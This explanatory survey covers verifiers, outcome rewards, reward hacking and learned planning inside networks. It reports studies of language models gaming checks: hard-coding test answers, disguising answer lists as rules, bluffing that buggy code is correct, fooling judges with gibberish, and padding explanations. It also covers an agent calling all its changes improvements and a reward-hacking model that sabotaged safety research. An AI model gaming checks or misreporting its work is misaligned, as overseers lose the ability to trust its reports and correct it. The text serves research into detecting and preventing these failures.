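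GPT-4's figures for the Game of 24 were close to those in the example. It solved 5% of puzzles in one attempt, approved 10.4% of wrong answers and rejected 20.7% of correct ones. For 15 independent attempts, the formula predicts a success rate of about 26% with self-critique, but GPT-4 solved only 3%. This is probably because some puzzles are much harder than others. When GPT-4 can hardly ever solve a puzzle, the first answer it approves is almost certainly wrong. Mistaken critiques may also have made its later attempts worse.

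Repeated checking can also turn a moderate error rate per check into a very high one for final plans. Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 approved about 19% of invalid Blocksworld plans. (The figure is approximate because their error counts don't match the accuracy they report for this task.) If GPT-4 judged 15 invalid plans independently at that rate, it would approve at least one of them 95% of the time. This helps explain why Valmeekam and colleagues found that it approved 38 of 45 invalid final plans.

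Verifiers differ greatly in which mistakes they make. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects measurements from earlier work. One language model passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on a set of maths problems. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model tested on different data, passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. If 5% of attempts were correct, 12% of the answers the first verifier accepted would be right, compared with 62% for the second. When attempts take little compute, a strict verifier is usually better, because the system can try again after rejecting a correct answer.

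As with the ensembles of scorers, asking a verifier for several verdicts helps only if its mistakes vary from one verdict to the next. If a verifier wrongly approved 10% of bad plans and its verdicts were independent, requiring three positive verdicts would cut that rate to 0.1%. A majority vote among five verdicts raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on the larger Blocksworld problems from 79.7% to 84.6%, so some of its mistakes varied.

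### Scoring a plan before it is finished

Checking only finished plans wastes work when a mistake comes early. If a plan has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets the whole plan right only 36% of the time. Suppose a checker catches 80% of wrong steps as they occur and never rejects a correct one, and the model rewrites every step the checker rejects. The chance that an accepted step is right rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2), or about 99%, and the chance of a correct plan rises to 81%. If the checker catches only half of the wrong steps, the chance of a correct plan is 59%.

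This kind of repair is called *backtracking*. It is harder when a mistake becomes visible only several steps later, because the system has to work out how far back to go. *Beam search* instead keeps a few partial plans at a time. It extends each one by a step, scores the results and keeps the best few. It can't return to a partial plan it has dropped, so a single score that is too low can eliminate the only good solution.

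The scores can come from a separately trained evaluator or from the language model itself. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed such methods in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* and concluded that search works best when the finished answer can be checked reliably, as in maths and programming. In those areas, the reported gains from methods based on Monte Carlo tree search are often 10–40% over writing out a single answer.

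*Value-guided search* scores a partial attempt by its predicted chance of success. In *KARL* (2026), Databricks AI Research applied it to an agent that answers questions by searching a large collection of documents. The researchers let the agent finish many attempts, marked each one right or wrong, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the result from any point in an attempt. At each step, the agent writes two possible continuations and keeps the one with the higher predicted chance of success. It repeats the whole search several times and chooses among the answers by a vote, weighting each answer by its predicted chance of being right.

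With this method, the agent scored 70.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that each ask for one person or thing matching several clues. It scored 57.0% in a separate test without the search. Some of the gain comes from making more attempts, but weighted voting also beat a simple majority vote, so the value model's scores were useful. Returning the single highest-scoring answer worked worse than weighted voting. This is consistent with the optimizer's curse, since one overrated attempt can win a best-of-N comparison, but the other attempts may outvote it.

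The agent could also combine its attempts without the value model, by reading all its answers and writing a final one. On questions about internal company notes, the final answer was better than all five separate attempts 23.7% of the time. This method worked on all six benchmarks the researchers tried, but on BrowseComp-Plus it levelled off below value-guided search.

A system can also use a learned value to choose which candidates to test. *MaxCode* (Ou, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to make programs run faster. Running every revision takes too long, so a value model ranks many revisions and the system runs only the most promising. The system then uses the measured speed to choose which one to keep, so a bad prediction cannot make a slow program count as fast. Another model turns the test results into a written diagnosis. Adding these diagnoses and a record of the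 best result so far raised the median speedup on one set of graphics-processor programs from 2.49 to 3.17 times.

### Agents that judge their own progress

A plan for Blocksworld contains everything needed to check it, but an agent that works for weeks on a website can't tell from its own notes whether more people are signing up. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) studied this problem with a small experiment. An agent repeatedly edited a website to increase signups, and a simulator calculated the number of signups based on features such as the number of steps, text length and page size. The agent had no access to the simulator.

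Park and Choi tested three ways of deciding whether to keep each change. In the first, the system accepted whatever the agent said was an improvement. In the second, a stronger model read the full files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, and was told to reject any change without good evidence for it. In the third, the system kept a change only if simulated signups rose. Each version had three runs of six changes, starting from an average of 33.3 signups.

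| Who decided | Changes accepted, of 18 | Accepted changes that lowered signups | Average peak signups | Average final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 18 | 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 9 | 4 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 8 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent described all 54 of its changes as improvements, but 56% didn't raise signups. In one run, its first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104 by removing steps and adding a clear button. It then added customer praise and another form, which sounded reasonable but lowered signups to 91. The stronger model was more selective, but it still accepted 4 of the 10 harmful changes and rejected 3 of the 8 useful ones.

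The zero in the last row follows from the rule for accepting changes, so it isn't a finding. In a second task, which tests the explanation better, the agent had to meet five written requirements, such as including an email field and keeping the text between 40 and 80 words. The stronger model could check these by reading the page, and it accepted no unproductive changes. Its errors on the first task therefore came mostly from missing information. When the agent judged itself, half of the accepted changes were still unproductive, so its self-reports were useless as a filter on both tasks.

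Seeing the exact numbers seems to have mattered less than having the simulator accept or reject each change. When Park and Choi told the agent only whether the simulator had accepted each change, the final average was 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback.

This was a pilot study with one agent and three runs for each version, too few to establish the ranking of the final scores. The simulator's formula was also invented, and the stronger model had no information about how heavily it penalised large pages. A model might predict real visitors' behaviour better or worse than it predicted the simulator's results.

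The simulator also accepted a change that a real website's owner might not want. Simulated signups rose when the agent removed the email verification step. The stronger model rejected that change because it would only add unverified signups.

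## Do outcome rewards prevent reward hacking?

An outcome reward keeps a learned evaluator's mistakes out of the score, but it measures only what its rule checks. Park and Choi's simulator, for example, approved the removal of email verification. Training reinforces any behaviour that satisfies the rule, including behaviour the designers would reject. Outcome rewards therefore remove value error as a cause of reward hacking, but not the other cause, reward misspecification.

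### Two definitions applied to a coding task

Suppose a language model writes programs and receives a reward of 1 for each program that passes a set of tests. Its designers want programs that work for users. The test result is a *proxy reward*, and the *true reward* is 1 if the program works for users and 0 if it doesn't. Before training, the model writes three kinds of program.

| Program | Share before training | Proxy reward | True reward |
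|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Buggy | 48% | 0 | 0 |
| Hard-coded answers to the tests | 2% | 1 | 0 |

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. In the coding task, a policy that always hard-codes its answers averages 1 on the tests and 0 for users. A policy that writes correct and buggy programs equally often averages 0.5 on both. The two rewards put these policies in opposite orders, so they are hackable.

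Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable when a policy can vary its action probabilities freely, with the same exceptions as for exploitable world models. The coding task shows why. If the model had to write the same kind of program every time, it would have only three policies (correct, buggy and hard-coded), and the two rewards would never rank any two of them in opposite orders. Hard-coding ties with correct programs on the tests and with buggy programs for users. A mixture of correct and buggy programs scores between the two, which puts it below hard-coding on the tests and above it for users.

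Nearly every set of tests is hackable by this standard. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it depends only on whether a bad pair of policies exists, not on whether training would ever move from one to the other.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as the model before training. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. A policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. In the coding task, the correlation r is about 0.96, so the tests are an excellent proxy. A model that learned always to hard-code would still be hacking them, because its true reward would fall from 0.5 to 0.

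A model that ended up writing correct programs 70% of the time and hard-coded ones 30% of the time would not be hacking by this definition, because its true reward would have risen to 0.7. Most people would still say it cheats on 30% of its programs.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the true gain. Measuring each reward in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

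where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the situations and actions of the two policies. This resembles Bakshi and Bose's guarantee for planners. If the coding model switches to writing only correct programs, χ² is 1 and the formula guarantees a gain of 0.36 in true reward (the actual gain is 0.5). If it switches to hard-coding, which it used to do only 2% of the time, χ² is 49 and the formula allows a loss of 0.51. A penalty on χ² therefore discourages hard-coding far more than it discourages correct programs.

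Laidlaw and colleagues tested such penalties in simulations where the proxy was often an exact calculation. In one, self-driving cars were rewarded for the average speed of all traffic, while the true reward was minus the total commuting time. Trained on speed alone, the cars blocked the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. Total commuting time was about 25 times that of the base policy, compared with about half with the best penalty. But they chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the true reward, which real designers usually cannot do.

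### Passing a check without finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found language models passing an exact check without doing the task. Each problem describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A program then checks that the rule gives every train the correct label.

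Some models passed by listing the answers, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound". Others disguised the list as a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1, or car 10_1", with a car number for each eastbound train. Both versions give all the right labels but can't be used to classify a new train.

Helff and colleagues detected these shortcuts by renaming every train and car and running the same answer through the checker again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming but a list of names fails, so an answer that passes the original check and fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut. The method needs only the model's final answer, so it works on models whose internals are secret. It would miss a list that identified each train by the colours and lengths of its cars.

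Each model received 1,000 problems in four tiers of difficulty. Accuracy in the table is the share of problems solved under the renamed check.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 problems | Accuracy on the hardest tier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
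| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 2% |

More than 90% of the shortcuts occurred on the harder half of the problems. GPT-5 mini also took more shortcuts when it could use more computation on each answer.

Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with verifiable rewards take shortcuts. Their comparison between models is weak support for this, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained GPT-5, and two OLMo-3 models that had such training took no shortcuts. The contrast between OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1 is more informative, because OLMo-3.1 had the same kind of training for longer.

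Their best evidence is a controlled experiment in which they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on these problems for about 500 steps, one with the original check as its reward and the other with the renamed check. In the first run, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The original score kept climbing while the renamed one levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run there was almost no gap. Both rewards were exact programs, so a better rule was enough to remove the incentive for this shortcut.

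### Right answers by wrong methods

A correct final answer also doesn't show whether a model used the reasoning the problem was meant to test. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for scientific problems that models solved by guessing, numerical search or incomplete enumeration instead. Such solutions made up 2.2% of solutions to common maths problems, 28.3% at Olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Across frontier models, they accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers marked correct.

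These figures come from a language-model judge. On 300 solutions that experts had also labelled, it flagged only 61% of the ones the experts called hacked, and about a third of the solutions it flagged were ones the experts had accepted. These errors largely cancelled out, so its overall rate of 32.4% was close to the experts' 35.2%. The totals are therefore more reliable than the labels on individual solutions.

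Whether such a solution is a failure depends on what the user wanted. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby, and multiplied candidates until one set matched. The answer is certainly right, because a number has only one prime factorisation. This solution would satisfy someone who needed the factors but not an examiner testing number theory.

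When Ren and colleagues told a model to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if it had no valid derivation, its accuracy on hard maths problems fell from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell much less, from 41.2% to 35.2%. They studied only how models answer after training, but a reward that checked only the final answer would reinforce correct answers reached by shortcuts as much as properly derived ones.

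### Rewards that teach a model to bluff

Tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies how this asymmetry affects a model that reviews code. The model can call a program buggy and give an input on which it fails, which a test can confirm. It can also call the program correct, but this claim has to be accepted without proof, so the model is always rewarded for making it, even when the program is buggy.

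Let b be the payment for saying "correct", r the payment for a confirmed failure, and p the chance that the model's proposed input really does expose the bug. Bluffing pays b and an honest attempt pays pr on average, so training should favour honesty when

pr / b > 1

One of Bottman and Oblomkov's code models started with p = 0.735, so with b = 1, r has to exceed about 1.36. They tested this threshold in seven settings, covering code, logic puzzles and maths questions the model could decline to answer. No run that started above the threshold ended in near-total bluffing.

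A model below the threshold can still avoid collapse by getting better at finding bugs, because as p rises, pr may exceed b before the model stops making honest attempts. When attempts were instead rewarded at random, with the same average reward at the start, improvement brought no extra reward, and every run below the threshold collapsed.

Rewarding bug-finding much more heavily causes the opposite mistake. At pr/b = 3, the two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. It worked better to give a large reward until the model had improved and then reduce it. On a harder set of logic puzzles, this kept the model at least 67% honest at pr/b = 0.92. A model trained at that ratio from the start was at most 47% honest after 160 steps.

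In one of the logic settings, the researchers could still read the right answer from the internal activations of a model that had learned to bluff, so the model had kept the information but learned not to output it. The researchers deliberately withheld the check on "correct" so that every buggy program represented one that real tests would miss. The strength of the effect in ordinary coding depends on how many bugs get past the tests.

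### How models hack learned judges

Exact checks also make mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular programs for marking maths answers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they rejected an average of 14% of correct answers, often because the model had written the answer in a different form, such as 90° instead of 0.5π. A false rejection withholds a reward the model earned, but it doesn't reward a wrong answer.

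Letting a small language model recheck the rejected answers raised the trained model's average score from 55.0 to 57.3. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned this judge, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. After about 450 rounds of training against the improved judge, the model began to answer with a lone "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the judge often marked correct. The model's reward rose sharply while its real accuracy collapsed. As with Bakshi and Bose's robot scorers, the judge's accuracy on ordinary examples had not revealed this weakness.

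Another learned judge, xVerify, resisted reward hacking, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marking throughout training. xVerify gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more opportunity to influence the verdict.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, November 2026) shows how to predict which weakness a model will exploit first. Training can reinforce a trick only if the model tries it and the judge accepts it. The paper therefore defines a trick's *exposure* as the share of the model's responses that use it, multiplied by the judge's chance of accepting it. With 256 responses per training step, a trick that appears in 1% of responses and is accepted 90% of the time earns about 2.3 rewards per step. One that appears in 4% and is accepted 60% of the time earns about 6.1, so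 the model should exploit it first even though the judge is more likely to catch it.

Lyu and colleagues did 36 main training runs with seven judges, and models exploited a trick in 12 of the runs. The first trick exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but in just 6 of those runs it was also the trick the judge accepted most often. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once one trick dominates the responses, another that the judge accepts more often can replace it.

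All the exploitation happened on hard problems. Under GRPO, an accepted trick gets a larger advantage when most other attempts at the same problem fail, so its advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

The model rarely tried these tricks on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained one, and the model never exploited a loophole in runs that started without added examples. Lyu and colleagues had to add examples of the tricks to the fine-tuning data, where they made up about a quarter of the examples in most runs and 3–4% in a later test. Their results show which loophole a model will find first, but not how often an ordinary model would find one.

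Judges that score open-ended answers against a list of criteria can fail more gradually. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge. Of the criteria that the model had newly learned to satisfy according to this judge, a reference panel rejected about 39% early in training and about 64% by the end. The pattern was the same for models of three sizes.

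### The same task with different rewards

Several experiments keep the task fixed and change only the reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One reward came from a rule that checked the answer. The other was a score from 1 to 5 given by a language model that could see the right answer. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

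| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Rule | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Judge | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, with KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, with gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a safeguard, the judge was so easy to fool that the larger model ended up far worse than before training. Ackermann and colleagues observed models adding stray brackets and made-up formatting tags. *Gradient regularisation* discourages solutions where a small change to the model's parameters sharply changes the reward, since a sudden peak in the reward often comes from a flaw in the judge. This safeguard recovered much of the loss, but the rule still worked better. The judge had only 1.5 billion parameters, so a stronger one might narrow the gap.

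*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the learned judge did better than several programs. The model has to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a request by naming which of the request's ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true reward is high when the model names those features and no others. It averaged 0.73 before training.

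| Reward used in training | True reward after training |
|---|---|
| The true reward itself | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| True reward, with a language model identifying the features named | 0.87 |
| Is the stated decision right? | 0.71 |
| Does the explanation name the features that mattered? (extra ones cost nothing) | 0.69 |
| Are the named features enough to settle the decision? | 0.67 and 0.64 |

The last two rewards are exact programs, and the model hacked both by padding its explanations. Naming an extra feature never lowers either score, so the model learned to name seven or eight when three might have been enough. In runs with the last reward, the proxy score on new problems was 0.94 while the true reward fell.

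The reward for the right decision failed without any reward hacking. Almost every attempt already made the right decision, so GRPO had no learning signal in 137 of 150 training steps.

The language-model judge caused no measurable harm, but it was tested in only one run and only had to identify which features an explanation named. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software and models, the last reward in the table lowered the true result in all ten runs, though by 0.02–0.10 rather than about 0.22.

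Together, the two experiments suggest that how easily a reward can be hacked depends less on whether it is a program or a trained model than on whether it overrates something the model being trained can easily do. A rule that compares an answer with a key overrates few such behaviors. Learned judges overrate many that nobody chose or knows about, which makes them riskier in practice, but a program that measures the wrong thing can be just as easy to exploit.

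### Does cheating spread?

Coding agents can sometimes change how their work is checked. Helff and colleagues cite reports of models overwriting tests, replacing the function that computes their score, or ending a program early so that it registers as a pass. One of these reports is *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether a model that learns such cheating also starts to misbehave elsewhere. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. Once it had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious requests and tried to sabotage safety research, although the training had rewarded neither. Safety training on ordinary conversations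 improved its behaviour in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the spread from cheating to wider misconduct, even though the model still cheated. This suggests that the wider misconduct came partly from learning to break rules, not from the shortcuts alone. Because the researchers supplied the information about cheating, the experiment shows that this spread can happen, but not how often it does in normal training.

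A narrower kind of spread occurs when a model uses the same trick on a new task. Arunkumar and colleagues took the model that had learned to pad its explanations and tested it on real security policies it had never seen. It still named nearly every feature, but it got the highest overall score of all the models they compared because the scoring formula penalised padding only lightly on these policies.

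### Outcomes that arrive too late

An outcome reward is available only if the outcome occurs and someone can observe it in time for the system to learn from it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, advises making the task verifiable wherever possible. For many goals, doing so means replacing the result that matters with one that is easier to measure.

When results are slow, designers must choose between the two errors. If a treatment takes five years to show its benefit, they can reward an early sign such as lower blood pressure, which introduces some misspecification, or train a network to predict the five-year result, which introduces some value error. They can correct the network with records of past patients, but those records describe the treatments doctors gave, and the system may recommend something else.

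Delay also makes harm harder to notice in individual actions. In a diabetes simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could choose doses only slightly smaller than the base policy's and still, over time, push the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalizing unusual doses did not produce a better policy than the base policy, but penalizing unusual blood-sugar levels did. The designers therefore had to monitor the patient's condition as it developed, as well as each decision.

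Outcome rewards give almost no signal about rare failures. If an agent causes a serious accident once in 10,000 tasks, GRPO with eight attempts per task will see an accident in about one group in 1,250. In all the other groups, the attempts look equally safe. Rare failures are also hard to measure in testing. An agent must complete about 30,000 tasks without an accident before testers can be 95% confident that its accident rate is below 1 in 10,000. To detect reliably that one agent has twice the accident rate of another, testers need more than 200,000 tasks with each. Designers can reward agents for avoiding near misses, which are more common, but an agent may learn to avoid the near misses that are recorded without becoming safer.

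If a failure is irreversible, a check that waits for the outcome comes too late to prevent it. To learn from experience not to delete a company's only copy of its records, an agent would have to delete them at least once. Simulated failures avoid this harm. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, tested lockdown policies on a simulated pandemic, where a real trial would be unacceptable. But designers decide which consequences a simulation includes, and in the pandemic study the proxy reward left out the political damage from some decisions.

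Some outcomes are never observed. A security flaw may stay in a program for years without anyone finding it, and a reward based on reported flaws gives that program the same score as a secure one. Training then favours programs with well-hidden flaws as much as secure ones. Inspecting a random sample of programs more thoroughly helps only with flaws the inspectors can recognise.

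## Does a network trained on outcomes plan towards those outcomes?

A reward that measures exactly what the designers want can still produce a system that pursues something else. During training, the reward determines how the network's weights change. After training, the network picks actions by applying those weights to its current input, and the reward isn't involved unless the designers provide it as an input. Training only required the network's way of comparing actions to agree with the reward in the situations that came up during training.

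### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the standard vocabulary for this problem. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Useful behaviour isn't enough to qualify. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because only its designer did any searching.

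Training is an optimiser in the sense that it searches through possible weights for a network that scores well on the *base objective*, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected return. If the resulting network also runs a search of its own, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa" being their opposite of "meta"), and they call the criterion it uses in that search the *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion training happened to find that performed well on the training tasks, and no programmer writes it.

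In one example, an agent learns to navigate mazes and earns 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every maze. Because the reward doesn't distinguish between these objectives, which one the network learns depends on which is easier to learn. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. There, an agent that had learned to reach something red would go to the red objects, navigating as skilfully as before.

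The *inner alignment* problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and the *outer alignment* problem is to correct reward misspecification. Exact outcome rewards can help with outer alignment, but they do not solve inner alignment.

Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution, which selects organisms for how many copies of their genes they pass on. Evolution produced human brains that plan, but few people plan to spread their genes, and some decide not to have children. The paper offers this only as an analogy. In 2019 there was no clear example of a trained network whose internal objective differed from the one it was trained on.

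### The coin at the end of the level

Two years later, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that trained agents can behave like the one in the maze example. In this failure, which they call *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent stays competent in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal, and so earns little reward.

The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. The researchers trained the agent with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally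 ignored the coin and ran to the end.

An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate is a poor guide to its goal. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline that moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that their own agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see the coin, so the coin probably had some influence on their agent.

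They also examined the critic, which had learned from the same rewards. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and adding or removing the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's value peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the policy passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy had apparently learned to move right, and the critic to value being at the wall. A planner that used this critic to score its plans would have stopped at the wall but still ignored the coin.

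In another of their experiments, an agent learned to treat a means as a goal. It earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

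These agents pursued the wrong target competently, but the experiments don't show that they planned. A network could have learned to run to the right as a reflex, without comparing possible futures. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. Demonstrating it requires evidence about the network's internal computation.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A recurrent network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) plays Sokoban without built-in search or a built-in model of the game. It repeats its internal computation several times before each move, and it solves more levels if it gets extra time at the start.

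In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions formed connected routes, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets and became more accurate with extra thinking time.

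To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels where either the agent or a box could take a short route or a long one. They then changed the network's activations so that the short route looked unused and the long one looked planned. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these changes, and after changes of similar size based on random probes.

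| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random change | Box's route | Box's route, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network's plans therefore affect its actions, but the evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show cases where the decoded plan changed from a blocked route to a longer open one. This looks like evaluation, but they did not find a score for either route.

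Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) did look for such scores in a similar study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They found that a probe could predict more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance, then trained other probes to recover the output of the network's critic. A probe that read the whole board explained 97.7–99.7% of the variation in that output, probably by counting the squares the agent still had to cross, since every step costs 0.1 points. Probes that read one square at a time explained 41.0–79.2%, and nothing in their output matched the values of separate plans. The researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value.

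A year later, much the same group traced the network's weights and reached a different conclusion. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that 59 of the 96 channels in the network's hidden state store the plan. A high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in the channel's direction. The weights extend each route one square at a time. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it. Where two routes compete for a box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. Erasing the stored contents of these 59 channels at each step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

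The researchers regard these activations as a kind of learned value function, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and their strength determines which route the agent takes. Unlike the reward, however, the activations don't account for a route's length. Each step costs 0.1, so a longer route should have a lower value. To show this difference, the researchers built a level with routes of 13 and 7 steps and wrote all but the last two squares of each into the network's memory. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network seems to favour whichever route connects first, which in normal play is usually the shortest.

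On this evidence, Taufeeque and colleagues say they have found an agentic mesa-optimiser whose values differ harmlessly from its training reward. The planning mechanism is well supported, and they found its main parts in four other trained networks. The claim about values depends on what counts as an objective. The activations determine which of the competing routes the network takes, but nobody has found a number in the network that represents how good a whole plan is. The network also preferred the longer route only after the researchers had written half-finished plans into its memory.

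### Look-ahead in a chess network

Evidence from chess is similar but less complete. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. This network can suggest a move without search. They chose positions with a single best line of play. Altering the activations on the squares of certain future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's output, and some parts of the network carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

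*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that a chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this varies greatly between positions. Considering several lines suggests that the network compares them somehow, but these findings concern the moves it represents, not the values it might use to choose between them.

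A network can also look ahead correctly and still play a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests by Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network loses a correct solution, and attributes the failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. Finding a planning mechanism in a network therefore doesn't establish that the mechanism controls the network's decisions.

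### Is reward the target of a trained agent?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents will probably not have reward as their main goal. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. The argument covers *policy-gradient* methods without a model of the environment, such as PPO. In their simplest form, these methods change the weights θ after an action a in state s by

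Δθ = η · A · ∇ log π(a|s)

where η is the step size, A is the advantage, and the last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward enters only through A, which sets the size and sign of the change. The network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input or represent it at all.

Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot may learn that the button changes its weights. By then, training has shaped it to clear rubbish, not to get the button pressed. If it pressed the button itself, training would make it press the button more and clear less rubbish, so a robot that plans to clear rubbish has a reason to leave the button alone.

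Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally strongly for everything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the goal or, in a maze with a red goal, reaching something red. Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs require the agent to keep trying every action, which would soon destroy an agent in the real world.

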